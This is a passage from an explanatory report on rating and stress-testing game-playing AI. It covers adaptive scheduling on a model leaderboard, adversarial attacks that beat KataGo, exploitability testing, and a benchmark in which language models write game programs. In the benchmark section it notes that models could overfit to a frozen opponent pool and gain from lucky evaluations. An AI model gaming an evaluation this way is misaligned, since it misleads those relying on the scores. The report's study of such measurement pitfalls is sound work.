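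Across 39 models and ten games, the scheduler played 147,015 matches ("episodes" in Plomecka and colleagues' paper) instead of the 384,200 needed to meet the full targets. This cut the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million, almost three quarters of which went on poker. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. The software mistakenly counted each match in the two team games four times, which made its estimates appear certain too soon. This hardly affects the overall 61.7% saving in matches, since the saving in the other eight games was 61.9%.

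### A check against a complete round-robin

To test whether the scheduler stays accurate with fewer matches, the researchers replayed an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 matches of a full round-robin. They let the scheduler draw results from the records, repeated this with 200 random orderings, and compared its accuracy with that of the same number of matches spread evenly over all pairs.

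| | Scheduler | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Matches used | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Pairs in the same order as in the full tournament | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Same five models at the top | 100% of replays | 54.5% of replays |
| Typical error in a rating | 36 points | 34 points |

The scheduler recovered the order better than the even spread, which needed about 60% of the tournament to match it. The scheduler's ratings were no more accurate, though. The top two models were only 7 points apart in the full tournament, and the scheduler reversed them in 77.5% of replays, while the even spread did so in 47%. Chance alone would reverse a near-tie about half the time, so the scheduler's choice of matches may have pushed the two ratings in a consistent direction.

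The check covers a single game. The simulated tournaments had more players, but their results followed the Elo formula exactly, so the simulations could not reveal problems caused by cycles.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

The platform's unified leaderboard fits one rating per model to all ten games, with equal total weight for each game. These were the top five of 39 on November 11, 2026:

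| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416 to 432 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354 to 368 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349 to 364 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306 to 321 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277 to 290 |

The leader's 63-point margin over the runner-up corresponds to winning about 59% of their matches. Further down, the ratings are closer together, and the data clearly separate only 11 of the 38 pairs of adjacent models. Gemini 4 Carbon was first in six of the nine games it played and last of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes.

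### When the schedule changes the rating

That unevenness between games shifted ratings in another simulation. Plomecka and colleagues removed one model at a time and let the scheduler bring it back as a newcomer, simulating match results from the ratings they had fitted for each game. The top three models should have returned to their old ratings but ended 61 to 71 points lower, while GPT-5.6 Luna, near the bottom, ended 22 points higher.

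The cause was the choice of opponents rather than luck. Replacing the random results with their expected values moved no model's final rating by more than 2.5 points. In 98% of pairings where the newcomer's rating in that game differed from its opponent's by 400 points or more, the simulated scheduler stopped after two matches, whereas the live system played an average of 6.9. The newcomers therefore played a larger share of their matches against opponents with similar ratings.

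A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a model wins 91% of its matches against an opponent in one game and 50% in another. With 20 matches in each, it wins about 70% overall, which corresponds to a lead of 151 points. If the scheduler stops the lopsided game after two matches, the model wins about 54% overall and its lead falls to 26 points. It plays exactly as well as before. (Equal weights for the ten games do not cancel the effect, because the newcomer still has a smaller share of the matches in the lopsided game.)

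The split would not matter if the model had the same lead in both games. On Game Arena, the gap between a model and an opponent averages 235 points within a single game but only 92 on the unified scale, so no single number can fit all ten games. This is a practical case of the theorem by Hamilton and colleagues, and it shows that the choice of schedule can change a rating by several times the width of its published interval, which measures only chance variation in the results of the matches played.

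The old ratings also depend on the live scheduler's choices, so they are not a neutral standard. The order at the top is more secure than the numbers, since the same four models filled the top four places under five of six other ways of combining the games.

Uneven schedules can also favour particular competitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes unbiased sampling of pairs. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the paper found that Chatbot Arena showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open models, and removed fewer closed models. More matches make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more data on what voters like.

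### What does "the same rating" mean a year later?

Game Arena retired six models from scheduling in early October 2026 but kept their results. Gemini 4 Carbon was added later and never played any of them. Its rating is 260 points higher than that of o3, one of the retired models, and this gap implies that it would win 82% of their matches. That prediction is based entirely on their results against common opponents.

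The scale needs a fixed point as well. If the weakest model always gets 0, a new and weaker model raises everyone else's rating. Plomecka and colleagues instead hold constant the average rating of 15 models that did not change between the first release, with 23 models, and the November one. This keeps the scale from sliding as a whole, but individual ratings still move:

| Model | First release | November 2026 | What changed |
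|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 311 | 284 | Only the opponents and matches |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 243 | 222 | Only the opponents and matches |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62 | 81 | Only the opponents and matches |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 147 | Also the code that connects it to the games |

Among the 15 unchanged models, ratings fell for four of the five highest-rated and rose for most of the others. Only two of their 105 pairs changed order, so the ranking changed much less than the ratings did. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of eight models that gained when the platform updated its connecting code, which in effect made it a different player under the same name.

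A rating keeps its meaning over time if it refers to an opponent that never changes. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used such an opponent for Hex, a board game that the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The study set perfect play at 0, so a rating of −500 means the same distance from perfection in any year, as long as the Elo formula holds. Chess and poker have no such program, but a developer can compare this year's model with last year's by having both play the same frozen opponents, the same number of times each. The reference pool from the MindGames competition makes this possible.

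## What can a high rating against a population hide?

Testing a player against a finite pool of opponents can reveal a weakness, but it cannot prove that the player has none. Elo, α-Rank and deviation ratings all share this limit because every rating in use comes from a finite pool.

Repeated rock-paper-scissors shows how hard a weakness can be to detect. Suppose a program plays the even mixture throughout a 1,000-round match, unless its opponent opens with one particular sequence of ten throws. After that sequence, the program throws rock every time. An opponent who throws at random will open this way about once in 59,049 matches, so in almost any pool the program will look exactly like the even mixture. But an opponent who knows the sequence can play it, switch to paper and win the remaining 990 rounds.

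### The Go program that lost to a weak player

KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go mostly by playing itself, had a weakness of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents for the sole purpose of beating it:

1. Freeze a copy of KataGo and have a new, untrained network play against it.
2. Train the new network only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
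3. When the new player looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the new player wins often enough, move on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attacker had no access to its weights.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation spent on KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

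They repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The table shows the attacker's win rate as KataGo searches more; a visit is roughly one position examined.

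| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, patched version | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, patched version | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Searching with ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence.

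The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. This creates a cycle, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker that beats KataGo. The Elo formula would put the attacker 623 points above KataGo if it used only the games at 4,096 visits.

Such a cycle is surprising at this level because the spinning-top model predicts few cycles near perfect play. One explanation is that KataGo is superhuman but still far from perfect play, so it belongs lower on the spinning top than its results against people suggest.

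Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

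### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such a ring. A comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved* estimates that these positions had been too rare in self-play for the network to learn how to judge them. The change worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games.

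Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

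| Defended program | New attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, after some training on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more than twice as much | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, after training on positions from later attacks too | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

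All five attackers used some form of the ring, but the defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when that network used 65,536 visits. One attacker trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

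The nine-round experiment directly tested whether a growing pool of opponents makes a player safe. By the end, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers, so its rating against that pool would have been excellent. But the ninth attacker, trained with about a quarter of the computation used to train the program, beat it in 42% of games.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that any fixed attack is easy to defend against, but new attacks remain hard to stop. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that there are a vast number of types of ring position. An attacker stops looking once it finds one that works, so each attacker covers a small and fairly arbitrary share of them.

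The vision transformer result rules out the convolutional design as the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that plays exactly as the learner does gives it little reason to explore. They suggest training against many more attackers, or with population methods such as PSRO, but did not test either at this scale. The KataGo training site reported in September 2026 that its public training run now uses transformer models. The 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness.

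### Training a new opponent for each test

The obvious remedy is to train a new opponent against each player under test instead of relying on a pool. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) developed a general method for this in *Approximate Exploitability*. The tested player is frozen, so the opponent faces an ordinary learning problem in which no one else adapts to it, and the best solution is a best response. Their program combines learning with a search that uses the tested player's move probabilities. In card games, it also uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each hidden hand is.

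In games small enough to solve exactly, the trained opponent usually won at least 95% of what a best response would win. In larger games, the trained opponent's winnings are only a lower bound on what a best response would win, as with the agents trained to beat Solly.

The trained opponent won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a reconstruction of the poker program Slumbot. The simpler attacker that the DeepStack researchers also used, limited to checking and calling in the first two betting rounds, had won 4,020 against the original Slumbot. Running only the more sophisticated attack would have revealed less than a third of the known weakness.

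In Go, Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to judge positions. The first version won 23% of games against the second, which puts it 207 Elo points behind. But an opponent trained to exploit them won about 20% of games against the first version and 40% against the second, so the stronger version was apparently easier to exploit. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so the first version may have weaknesses that this attack missed. When Timbers and colleagues trained their opponent against gradually deeper search, as Wang and colleagues also did, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues give its win rates as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with its usual 800 simulations per move.

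Each experiment by Timbers and colleagues used about 128 Google TPU v4 chips to play games and four older chips to learn from them. The ring attacker used 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip. Playing against a large language model is far more expensive per game. A poker match on Game Arena costs $35, so 10,000 matches would cost $350,000, and reinforcement learning often needs many more. An opponent that predicts moves also needs the model's probabilities, which a company may not publish, although Timbers and colleagues note that an attacker can estimate them from repeated queries.

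*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, an alternative that takes less compute because it trains no opponent. It uses quality-diversity search to find game situations in which a player makes serious mistakes. This can reveal flaws quickly, but a bad move in one of these situations is weaker evidence than a lost game, because an opponent still has to bring the situation about.

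The amount of training an attacker needs is also informative. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues tested a player that always folds and a rough approximation of an equilibrium player. The two players' exact exploitabilities are almost equal, at 1 and 1.01, but the second was much harder to learn to exploit. A tester can therefore report both how much an attacker won and how much training it needed, as Tseng and colleagues do.

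### A wider range of teams in Pokémon

The attacks on KataGo targeted a player that had trained mostly against itself. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training covers a wider range of situations. It uses the official tournament format of Pokémon, in which each player has a team of six creatures, picks four for a battle and controls two at a time. There are roughly 10^139 possible teams, and a good move with one team may be a blunder with another.

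The researchers trained agents on 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams. The strongest agents first imitated moves from a collection of more than 700,000 human battles, then improved by reinforcement learning. Self-play after imitation was the best method with 1, 4 and 64 teams, and double oracle after imitation was the best with 16. The table shows how often the best single-team agent beat the best agents trained on more teams.

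| Opponent trained on | Win rate of single-team agent, with teams all agents knew | Win rate of single-team agent, with 72 unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 teams | 69.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 teams | 74.0% | 37.5% |
| 64 teams | 69.8% | 33.1% |

The single-team agent was 146 Elo points ahead of the 64-team agent with familiar teams and 122 points behind it with unfamiliar ones. A tester who used only familiar teams would have chosen the agent that performs worst with unfamiliar ones.

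Variety itself may not be the reason for the loss of strength. An agent that trains with 64 teams gets less practice with each one, unless it trains 64 times as long. The unseen teams also partly resembled the training teams, with an average similarity of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and about 0.95 for the closest pairs. The generalisation test is therefore easier than one with entirely unfamiliar teams would be.

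Training on more teams did not make the agents hard to beat. Angliss and colleagues trained an attacker against each of the best agents, and in nearly all cases it could win almost every game. The single-team agent resisted noticeably better than the others when its attacker started with no knowledge of the game, but it was close to fully exploitable when the attacker started from a policy trained to imitate human play. All the attackers used the same single team, so the test does not show how exploitable each agent was with its other teams.

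The single-team agent also played five-game series against people the researchers had asked to look for its weaknesses. It won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also beat Aaron Traylor, a former regional champion, although strong players learned to beat it after enough games. The researchers describe these results as anecdotal. Still, an agent that can beat an expert but loses almost every game to a trained attacker has the same kind of hidden weakness as KataGo.

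### First place on a frozen ladder

A pool can also hide a player's weaknesses when the developer sees the test results during development. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark in which language models write programs to play 12 games from an annual contest at Tsinghua University. The opponents are 1,920 programs written by human contestants, in pools of 44 to 323 per game. These programs and their ratings are fixed.

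For each game, a model starts with the rules and one sample program, then revises its own program. To guide its revisions, it can play 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and study the replays. It can also request 16 evaluations against the full pool, each returning a rating, a rank and the result against every opponent. The final score is the best rating any version achieved. Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six games, and GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in four each. No model came first in the other six games.

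A new program can rank first under this method without beating the leader. The method fits a Bradley–Terry rating to the program's results while holding the opponents' ratings fixed, and adds one imaginary draw against an opponent of average rating to keep the rating finite. Suppose a pool has a leader rated 1700 and nine others rated 1500, and a new program plays each of them once. If it loses to the leader and beats the other nine, its rating is about 1848, which puts it first.

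First place also doesn't measure success against new opponents, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Training and evaluation use the same pool, so a model can add a rule that helps only against particular frozen programs. Choosing the best of many evaluations favours lucky results. If 16 versions were equally good and chance affected each rating independently, the highest rating would overstate a version's strength by about 1.8 standard errors on average. A run ends as soon as a version reaches first place, so one lucky evaluation can decide its result. Yang and colleagues reduce the effect of luck by reporting the median of three runs.

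Some evidence suggests that the models learned more than tricks against particular opponents. GLM-5.3 rose from 41st to second in Dorado, a game about mining and recruiting heroes, through changes that would help against most opponents, such as sending miners to different mines and upgrading two heroes instead of several. Tripling its usual budget in four games where it had done poorly left its best rating unchanged in two of them, so models apparently cannot gain much just by querying the pool more often. Playing training matches against only the top four opponents also gave the lowest rating in all three games used to compare ways of choosing opponents.

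The organisers could measure the difference directly by hiding a third of the programs in each game, giving feedback only from the rest, and testing the final version once against the hidden ones. They would have to divide the programs by author, because some contestants entered several related versions and a hidden program could otherwise be a near-copy of a familiar one. In the repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark, a learner's score against familiar bots overstated its general ability by more than 90 points per match.

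A held-out pool estimates the average result against new opponents of the same kind. It is a poor guide to results against other kinds of opponent, such as the language models that the Exploding Kittens agents faced. It also cannot measure the worst case, since none of the hidden programs was written to beat the program under test. If developers can test against the pool repeatedly, they can tune their programs to it, as they can with a ladder.

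### When the average is the right measure

A worst-case score can also mislead, because it may give most weight to an opponent the player will never meet. Contestants at Tsinghua climbed their ladder by choosing matches freely and revising their programs. For them, the average result against the other programs on the ladder was what counted, and a program suited to those opponents deserved to win.

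Suppose half the players on a rock-paper-scissors ladder always throw rock, a quarter always throw paper and a quarter always throw scissors. A player who always throws paper averages 1/2 − 1/4 = +0.25 per round, while a cautious player who picks each move with equal probability averages 0 and finishes lower.

The answer changes if some opponents come prepared. Let q be the share of opponents who know that the player always throws paper and reply with scissors, while the rest of the field stays as before. The paper player then earns

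(1 − q) × 0.25 − q

per round, which is positive only if q is below 0.2. Paper is the better choice if fewer than one opponent in five is prepared, and the even mixture is better if more are. People who disagree about average and worst-case scores often disagree about the size of q.

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no fundamental trade-off between doing well on average and being hard to exploit. A Go player has no need to hide its moves by randomising, and a perfect player would never throw away a won position against any opponent. If they are right, KataGo's weakness did not improve its results against other opponents, whereas a poker player who bluffs more against timid opponents wins more from them but becomes easier to exploit.

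The size of q also depends on how easily opponents can study the player. Timbers and colleagues suggest that if outsiders have little access to a program, a tester can reasonably give more weight to its ordinary results. But q can rise quickly once a weakness is public. Until 2022, KataGo's results against people were a good guide to how it would do against the next person. After Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, other players learned it from the example games and also used it to beat FineArt, a closed program from Tencent, although the original attacker had trained only on KataGo.
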